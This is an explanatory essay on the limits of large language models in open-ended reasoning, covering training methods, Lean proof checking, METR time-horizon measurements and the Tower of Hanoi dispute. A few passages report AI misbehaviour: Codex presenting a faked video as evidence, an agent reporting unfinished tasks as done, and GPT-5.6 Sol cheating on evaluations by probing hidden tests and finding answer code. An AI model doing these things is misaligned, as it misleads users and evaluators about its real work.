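# Limits of large language models on open-ended reasoning, and how to tell real progress from more ambitious use

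## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program that takes text, such as a question, a half-written program or a list of instructions, and produces a likely continuation. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, people have used these models for correspondence, programming and, increasingly, research. Early requests were mostly small, such as a paragraph or a single function. Many users now hand over a whole project in one message and come back when the model has stopped. A single-prompt task is work done this way, from one request and with no human help until the end.

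People who work this way tend to report that each new model finishes larger tasks and that the remaining failures look a lot like the old ones.

Examples of larger tasks are easy to find. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison describes giving Anthropic's Claude models access to five microphones in a room full of boxes and asking them to find the source of a beep. He reports that they located it to within about 40 centimetres. In a passage Willison reposted in February 2026, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy wrote that AI programming tools "basically didn't work before December" and now complete large, long jobs.

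The familiar failures are just as easy to find. Dan Luu (2026), in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, recalls using Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, in mid-2025 to find which change to a piece of software had introduced a bug. Codex named several wrong changes, then a plausible one, and supplied a video of the feature working before that change and broken after it. Luu tried it by hand and found that the video came from an artificial browser environment that faked the result. The next change Codex named was the right one. The exercise still saved a lot of time, and Luu began using such tools more. A year later the mathematician Aaron Pixton (2026), in *Large Language Models in Math*, asked a model to prove a statement by a method he suggested. Three of the four substantial steps in its answer relied on believable intermediate claims supported by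 sketchy or incorrect arguments. Pixton spent a few days trying to repair these steps before replacing them with an argument of his own.

In both stories, convincing material takes the place of evidence. But the first request was to trace a bug, and the second, a year later, was to prove a new piece of mathematics. Someone who looked only at the failures might conclude that nothing had changed.

As of December 2026, the strongest public models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 series and Google's Gemini 4. They carry out long programming jobs from little more than a goal and a set of tools. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. Claims about what models cannot do therefore need a date. For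 example, a commenter on *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026), an essay from July, offered the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an absurdly high bar four months before it was proved.

### Three readings

The most pessimistic reading of all this is that models have stalled on open-ended work. A task is open-ended if whoever does it must decide part of its goal, its method or its standard of success. Pixton contrasts "prove or disprove P", where P is an exact mathematical statement, with "come up with a good formula for X". Anyone in the field can say what would settle P, but deciding what counts as a good formula is part of the second problem. Pixton finds that models "seem to have some trouble" with requests for formulas and descriptions. On the pessimistic reading, his observation holds generally, and models have improved on tasks with exact answers but make the same mistakes at greater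 length on everything else.

The software trainer Jason Gorman (2026) comes close to this view on reliability in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*. He argues that going from 90% to 99% reliability, which cuts errors tenfold, takes as much work as reaching 90% did, and that reaching 99.9% takes the same amount again. Despite the title, this describes difficult progress more than a fixed limit. If every tenfold cut in errors takes about the same amount of work, developers can keep reducing errors by continuing to put in that work.

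A more favourable explanation is that the models have improved and users have responded by asking for more. Willison summarises an account by Max Woolf, a self-described sceptic, whose projects with AI programming tools grew from scripts that collect YouTube data to a port of scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning. Users who keep asking for more until the model fails will always see failures, even as the models improve. Requests can also grow faster than the models improve. In January 2026 Willison judged that the models of the previous November were only incrementally better than their predecessors, but that the improvement was enough to make many much harder programming problems solvable. This explanation fits almost any complaint, and it is only an excuse unless its defenders can show that the *same* request now gets a better answer.

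Or the models may have improved unevenly, a great deal in some kinds of work and hardly at all in others. Williams raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. People in the field call this unevenness a jagged frontier and disagree about how jagged it is. One commenter on *Current Limitations of LLMs* sees small areas of tested skill surrounded by a much larger range of ordinary work. Another replies that models learn whole categories at a time, so they pick up poetry along with other kinds of writing.

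Willison's experience with a strategy game he made conflicts with the simplest version of unevenness, in which progress stops wherever automatic scoring stops. As late as September 2026, he was reassuring audiences that designing a fun game remained a human skill. Then he told Claude Opus 5.5 that his game was not fun enough. The model spent 12 hours playtesting and rebalancing it, and Willison found the result deeply entertaining. This is one man's verdict on his own game, but the model improved a quality that no program can score.

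Giving the same open-ended task to last year's model and this year's would separate the three readings. If models have stalled, the new answer will be no better. If users have merely become more demanding, it will be clearly better. If progress is uneven, the result will depend on the kind of task. Few users run this comparison because they rarely need the same request answered twice.

### Longer work and new ideas

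Arguments on this subject often switch between whether a model can finish longer tasks and whether it can produce new ideas. Researchers measure the first ability by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, where length is the time a skilled human would need. They have no comparable measure of a model's ability to produce new ideas.

Porting scikit-learn is a long task, but it needs no new idea about machine learning because the library already exists. In Pixton's failed proof, the model did not complete the long task, but the proof's first step contained a small observation about the problem that he had not noticed. Whether that observation was new to mathematics is harder to determine. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers my current ai progress models*, a 2025 essay, describes an extreme hypothetical system that would have an even chance of completing,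 within hours, any familiar sort of task that would take a person a thousand years, but still could not come up with a new idea. The essay acknowledges that this combination would make little intuitive sense. It is still a coherent possibility, and evidence about long tasks alone could not rule it out.

RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) distinguishes solving computational problems from producing conceptual ideas. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was a huge advance, but the commentary classes it as an answer to a very hard, well-understood computational problem. A conceptual idea is one that a person can understand from an explanation and build on, such as August Kekulé's realisation that benzene is a ring. The commentary, published in June 2025, cites no known example of such an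 idea from a language model, and it predicts a long debate because "novel" and "useful" are vague words.

People are already having an argument of this sort about the Riemann proof. In March 2026, before the proof existed, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize the problem partly because they are fairly sure a proof needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams reports that the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere.

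### How a model learns

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the ones before it. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *RLP* (2025), which proposes an addition to this method, describes it as the standard objective for the first stage of training. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the procedure makes human writing as probable as it can. It favors true statements only indirectly, because human writing also includes errors, such as botched proofs on web forums.

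Further training shapes the model's answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces these preferences with an automatic check, and the model earns a reward when the check finds its answer to a problem correct. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) considers this an improvement because it needs no human feedback.

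Suppose the problem is 17 × 24. The model writes sixteen attempts, each with some working and a final answer. A simple rule, like the one in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), gives each attempt 1 if its answer matches the reference, 408, and 0 otherwise. Training makes the successful attempts more probable and the unsuccessful ones less so. Over many problems, the average reward rises, and the model becomes more likely to work in ways that tend to produce right answers. But the rule scores only the final answer. As *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, the method reinforces *any* reasoning that yields a correct answer, so an attempt with two mistakes that cancel out earns the full reward.

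A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often at length, before it answers. *2025: The year in LLMs* (Willison, 2025) dates the current form of this practice, together with RLVR, to OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024, after which nearly every major laboratory adopted it. An early post, *LLMs and computation complexity*, explains why writing out the steps helps. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token and has no hidden scratchpad, so a model that must answer at once can solve only problems that need little computation. Writing out the steps gives the model more computation and leaves the intermediate results in the text for later steps to use. The post also expressed doubt that running a model in a loop over a list of subtasks would get far with truly hard problems, but that doubt now looks mistaken.

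### Agents

The field now calls such a loop an agent. Anthropic's definition, which Willison quotes with approval, is "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model produces a command, such as one that runs a test or opens a file. Ordinary software executes the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces the next command. The loop continues until the model signals that the job is done or something else stops it.

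The programmer Michael Lynch (2026), in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, uses "agent" to mean only the software around the model, comparing the model to a brain and the agent to a body. He complains that agents have lagged behind models. In February 2025, his agent often reported tasks as finished when work had barely begun. In 2026, another agent split a new feature into ten subtasks and did them one at a time, though Lynch says it could easily have done them in parallel. He blames the software for this. If he is right, some mistakes that persist from one model to the next come from the software rather than the model.

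### Lean, and what an automatic check leaves out

RLVR is hard to apply to problems of the form "prove or disprove P". If the reward depends only on the verdict, true or false, random guessing earns it half the time, so the check has to cover the proof. Checking a proof written in ordinary prose takes an expert's time, and Pixton says that he might not try very hard to verify a long one from a model, because the work is heavy and the proof is likely to have a gap.

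Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, removes most of this burden. It tests whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results already in the system, according to the mathematician Kit Yates in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). People still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant. The system also becomes more useful as it grows. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop that put a proof of the prime number theorem into Lean, and the intermediate results are now in a shared library for anyone to build on.

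Until recently, the drawback was the labour of translation. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), John D. Cook roughly estimated that translating a 166-page OpenAI paper on the equations of fluid flow into Lean by hand would take 132,800 person-hours. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. Cook's figure rests on a guess that a page of research takes twenty times the effort of a textbook page, but the drop would still be enormous if he were wrong by a factor of ten.

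So answers to "prove or disprove P" can now be checked automatically, even when P is as hard as the Riemann hypothesis. "Find a good formula for X" is a different kind of request, as the Fibonacci numbers show. They run 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each the sum of the two before. That rule is a correct formula and is handy for computing the next term. A second formula uses powers of the golden ratio and shows that the numbers grow by a factor of about 1.618 at each step. A third adds up binomial coefficients and shows that the numbers count the ways to cover a strip with tiles of length one and two. Lean can confirm that all three are correct, but it can't rank them, because which one is good depends on what somebody wants to understand.

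This leaves training without an easy reward. The mathematician Daniel Litt, in remarks from July 2025 that Willison quoted, listed "unclear rewards" among the likely obstacles to high-quality research by AI, along with long-term planning and consistency. Researchers can use substitutes such as human preferences or scores from another model, and *Native Reasoning Models* is an attempt to train reasoning where no check exists. Open-ended tasks also tend to contain closed ones. Once somebody proposes a formula for X, "prove that this formula equals X" is an ordinary P. A model could propose ten thousand formulas and Lean could throw out the false ones, but a mathematician would still have no indication of which true ones to read first.

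## Measuring how long a task a model can finish

Progress is easiest to measure on tasks where a program can check whether the model succeeded. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed the best-known measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human. Unlike exam scores, time horizons put very weak and very strong models on one scale. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody can say how many points on an old, easy exam equal a point on a new, hard one. Two seconds of human work, however, is easy to compare with three hours.

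### From timed humans to a horizon

METR first pays people to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's regularly updated web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. If no one has completed a task, a researcher estimates the time. The tasks take from a few seconds to about 30 hours. For example, one task of about eight hours involves speeding up a Python tool for testing trades by writing special code for graphics chips.

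Next, the model attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve, which starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. METR gives the formula in an analysis from March 2026:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for a task and p is the model's predicted chance of success. The fitting procedure looks for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

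p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

When t equals h, the odds of success are even, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose a model makes ten attempts each at 15-minute, one-hour and four-hour tasks, and passes 8, 5 and 2 times respectively. Its odds of passing are 4, 1 and 1/4. The odds fall by a factor of four each time the task gets four times longer, so β is 1. The 50% horizon is one hour and the 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

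Suppose the data also included ten attempts at one-minute tasks, and the model failed one of them. The old curve gave odds of success of 60 to 1 at that length, or about 98%, so it fits this failure poorly. The new best fit is flatter, with β at about 0.72. The single failure lowers the 50% horizon only slightly, to 54 minutes, but cuts the 80% horizon almost in half, to 8 minutes.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can finish, though people often misread it as how long the agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it found that the agent always succeeded on about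 a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Resubmitting a failed request unchanged may therefore waste time.

METR bases its human times on people new to a project. Its two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, rather than someone who already knows the project. A task also has to be one connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't add up to a thousand-hour task.

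### The record so far

The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, slightly more than tripling each year. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of 228 tasks, up from 170. It included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. With the revised tasks, the estimated doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023 and from 109 to 89 for models since 2024.

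The trends for the old and new tasks are based on mostly the same models. METR attributes the faster growth on the new tasks to lower estimates for older models and higher ones for recent models. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new set is better but says its tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

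| Model | Date of estimate | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | January 2026 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | January 2026 | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |

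The top of the interval is about four times the bottom for the first three models and twelve times for Opus 4.6. When METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

METR's newest measurement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026 and added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones to the set. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in *The Information*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same article gives a doubling time for task length of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

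*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, attributed the fast pace since 2024 to rapid growth in reinforcement learning, which it said companies could not sustain for much more than a year. Its best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, with the time horizon again doubling every seven months, but the November figure shows no slowdown.

A doubling may not represent the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, GPT-4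 was at 4 minutes and OpenAI's o1 at 40, so most of that early growth was within this easier range, while the growth since then, from 40 minutes to a working week, was above it.

### Why the newest figures are weak

An ordinary exam stops distinguishing between the best models when their scores crowd together near the top. Lee's example is MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which the best models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so scores have little room to rise. METR's scale has no top score, but its estimates become unreliable once a model can solve the longest tasks in the set, because no longer tasks remain to show where it would start to fail. The estimate can then fall almost anywhere above a certain point. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the first estimate for Opus 4.6, about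 14 and a half hours, to eight hours or to twenty.

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but it is hard to measure how long people take to finish them. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more, and few experienced programmers can take a month off work to attempt one. In January 2026, METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November set are also estimates.

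METR compared estimates of task length with real timings, where it had both, and concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Errors this large make the result less precise, and they probably also inflate it, because the tasks labelled longest are likely to include many whose length was overestimated. Models that solve those tasks then look more capable than they are. METR's rough correction for this lowers the Opus 4.6 horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR could not rule out that the errors had no effect.

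Another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and accounting for the people who tried and failed raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because if every human time is wrong by the same factor, all the horizons shift together and the growth rate does not change. An error that grows with task length could change the growth rate, for instance if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for that.

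The statistical method adds some uncertainty too. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty on steep curves, which made all of them slightly too flat. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tested the effect of other choices. When it altered the data so that Opus 4.6 had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve, as in the worked example above, and there were too few very long tasks to correct it at the far end, so it crossed the 50% line later. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published also lowered the estimate, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply very good at a handful of optimisation problems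 among them.

METR's lowest adjusted figure for Opus 4.6 is about five hours, less than half the headline number but still more than eighty times the estimate for GPT-4. The uncertainty is far too small to account for the rise since 2023, but it makes comparisons between models released a few months apart unreliable.

Cheating also makes the horizon hard to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it found hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. Counting them as passes means the figure includes skill at getting round the test, while counting them as failures may leave out tasks the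 model could have done honestly.

### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted what the 50% horizon on software tasks would be at the end of the year. The best model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. At the long-run rate of a little under two doublings a year, the horizon would reach somewhat less than 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra predicted 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles.

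In February, Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her earlier forecast much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally and relied more on results from individual tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours. With ten months left in the year, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December. She now guessed that the time horizon would be more than 100 hours by then, if it could still be measured.

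A working week is about 40 hours, so the reported November figure is at the upper end of the range Cotra gave in January and well below her March guess. The comparison is loose because the November tasks differ from the ones she had in mind and stronger models have come out since GPT-6 Astra. Still, her January forecast looks better now than it did in March.

Cotra also doubted that the scale would keep its meaning for much longer tasks. One person has to fix a small bug from start to finish, because each step depends on the last. A project that would take one person months can usually be split among several people, and in her view it may be little more than a collection of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, an agent that can reliably do two weeks of work could make progress on projects of almost any size, and its time horizon would rise sharply without a matching gain in skill. Cotra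 expected this to work only partly, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly could take two months. Her colleague suggested instead measuring the calendar time that a large team would need.

### Fifty per cent or eighty

Critics argue that the headline number, the 50% time horizon, hides how unreliable the models are, since an employee who failed at half of their assignments would not keep the job. The 80% horizons are much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% when the model came out in August 2025. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. For Opus 4.6, METR's fit gives about 12 hours and 1 hour 10 minutes.

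METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates. If so, choosing the stricter standard delays each milestone without changing the direction of the trend. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon, a gap of roughly two and a half doublings, or ten months at four months per doubling. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for general readers, gives the same answer, with a second chart drawn at 80%. METR would not go as far as 99%, because that would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

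The figures for Opus 4.6 somewhat weaken this reply, since the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has grown from a factor of five to a factor of ten. In the discussion under *METR Time Horizons*, one commenter noticed that Opus 4.6 stood far above the trend at 50% but on a straight line with o3 and GPT-5.2 at 80%. Models may have learned to do harder tasks without becoming more dependable, but a curve that is too flat would produce the same pattern, because it raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR removed the failures on easy tasks as an experiment, the two horizons were 9 hours and a little over 2 hours, a factor of about four. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from occasional failures on trivial tasks. Users will encounter these failures, but they are a different problem from unreliability on long tasks.

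Which standard to use depends on the consequences of failure. Another commenter in that discussion points out that users need a high success rate when they can't easily check the result or when a mistake does damage. A programmer with good tests and a backup can run a job that fails half the time and throw away the failures. For a long argument in prose, the 80% standard is more appropriate, and even that may be too lenient.

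### What the tasks leave out

METR designs most of its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score, partly to be fair to the humans and models, since neither know the background. Real assignments tend to depend on earlier conversations, involve other people and change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. In its original paper, METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks. In later work, it found that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

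The speed of improvement may also differ between fields. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, from different starting points. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautions that progress on other work may not have sped up in the same way.

Companies have begun to publish horizons for their own employees' requests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data to estimate an 80% horizon of roughly 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times higher. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

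Part of this gap comes from the method. The higher figures were converted from a separate index of general capability rather than measured by METR, and employees sometimes ask for things no one could deliver, an objection Naam discusses. These problems are unlikely to explain a factor of 30. OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a smaller test in which six models attempted real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

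In its November update, METR tried to include some of this work in the measurement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Faisal reports that METR rated every model of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" on this task and Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR has too few tasks of this kind to fit a curve or work out a doubling time.

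## Finding out why long tasks fail

A longer task gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and in the simplest account of why long tasks fail, that is the whole explanation. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing is then p^n. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and solving for n gives the longest task the model can finish at that rate:

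n = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, while one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of finishing a 693-step task. The two models would differ by less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, even though the second can complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to explain how progress can look slow and fast at the same time. To go from 100 steps to 200, accuracy per step must rise from 99.31% to 99.65%. To double again to 400 steps, it must rise only to 99.83%. Each doubling needs half the improvement of the one before, so task length can keep doubling while scores on short questions hardly move.

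In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made similar assumptions in a talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces text one token at a time.) He worried that small errors add up until a long answer is almost sure to go wrong. The formula supports both conclusions, and the practical question is how fast p improves. The formula assumes that every step is equally risky and that the model never repairs a mistake. A programming agent that runs its tests and fixes what fails doesn't fit the second assumption. For such an agent, p is better read as the chance that it gets a step right or repairs it later.

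### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute a task would take a human. He used minutes because nobody can say how many steps a real programming task has. If he is right, the agent's chance of success declines exponentially with the length of the task, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to produce two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing one day's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing two.

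The idea is easy to test. If the risk is constant, the 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon (ln(0.5)/ln(0.8)). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about 3.9. Ord considered that close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise.

Later models fit a constant risk much worse. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, a post from December 2025, gives that model an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, so its 50% horizon was almost 11 times as long. For Opus 4.6, in 2026, the ratio was about 10. Constant risk would have given Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of nearly four hours instead of just over one. So the model fails more often on short tasks than it would under constant risk, and less often on very long ones. A commenter on the December post noted that Opus 4.5 passed about a quarter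 of the tasks of two to four hours but about half of those of four to sixteen hours. With so few tasks this could be luck, but under a fixed risk per minute the model should pass a smaller share of the longer tasks.

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which medical statisticians use to study survival:

p = e^(−(t/L)^k)

Here t is the human time for the task, L sets the overall scale, and k determines how the risk changes. The risk per minute is constant when k is 1, which gives Ord's curve, and falls as tasks get longer when k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Better models had a lower risk of failure throughout, but k showed no clear trend. The ratio of the two horizons on this curve is 3.1 raised to the power 1/k, so it is 6.6 when k is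 0.6 and 10 when k is slightly below 0.5.

Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He withdrew the constant-risk model and wrote that agents do better on very long tasks, and worse on short ones, than he had suggested.

Hamilton takes the falling risk as encouraging, because it suggests that agents overcome problems as they work instead of piling up errors. METR's data can't show this directly, because they don't include the point at which a failed attempt went wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve. Suppose an agent passes 90% of one kind of hour-long task and 10% of another, for an average of 50%. If the risk is constant within each kind, the agent passes 81% and 1% of the two-hour versions. The average is 41%, well above the 25% that a single half-life would give, even though the agent's risk of failure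 never falls as it works. Ord had raised this possibility in his first essay. METR found that GPT-5 consistently passes some tasks and consistently fails others of similar length, which makes it quite likely.

Human minutes are also a poor proxy for the number of steps an agent takes. Fithian found hardly any difference in difficulty between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, an agent that passed 90% of the two-minute tasks would pass only about 21% of the 30-minute ones.

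Part of the large ratio for Opus 4.6 also comes from how METR fits its curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares a dozen or so ways of fitting the data by how well each predicts results on held-out families of tasks. The best predictor used the same slope for every model, which would give every model the same ratio. The differences in ratio between models may therefore be mostly noise. The stronger evidence against constant risk is that k came out below 1 for every model.

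The shape of the curve matters a great deal to anyone who needs high reliability. The Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but by Ord's figures the Weibull's 99% horizon is only one-twentieth as long. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks, far more than METR has.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

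Accumulated errors became part of a public argument in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on puzzles that could be made gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to list every move, and beyond a certain number of disks their accuracy fell to zero. They also wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, although they had room for more. Many readers took this as proof that the models only memorise patterns.

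Critics replied that the models had run out of tokens. A tower of N disks needs at least 2^N − 1 moves, and each move took about ten tokens in the required format. The three models could write at most 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, including their reasoning, so none could have listed the 16,383 moves for 14 disks. One critic who reran the test found that above about seven disks, Claude stated the correct method and then wrote out moves without working through each one.

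Occasional wrong moves can explain failures at ten disks, which need only 1,023 moves, too few to run out of space. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish eight disks 77% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and twelve disks less than 2% of the time. The success rate drops this quickly because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, but on a chart of success by number of disks, the drop looks like a sudden collapse of reasoning.

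Failures on River Crossing, another of the puzzles, are harder to excuse. Pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The three-pair version has a short answer, and one person solved it by hand in a little over ten minutes. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed it in a couple of informal attempts each. They may have followed the rules of a more familiar version of the puzzle, which would be a mistake of reading or reasoning unrelated to length.

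Defenders of the Apple paper also replied that the models had received the instructions and still hadn't carried out the steps. That is true, and it may be all that matters to a user who needs all 1,023 moves. But the cause matters for predicting how the next model will do. If the cause is occasional slips, a model that slips half as often could finish puzzles twice as long, whereas an inability to reason would be harder to fix.

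### Supplying the plan

Sinha and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by removing the need to plan. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn they supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge and no decisions.

The first experiment used open models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without a mistake. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than small ones, though the small ones could already do each step.

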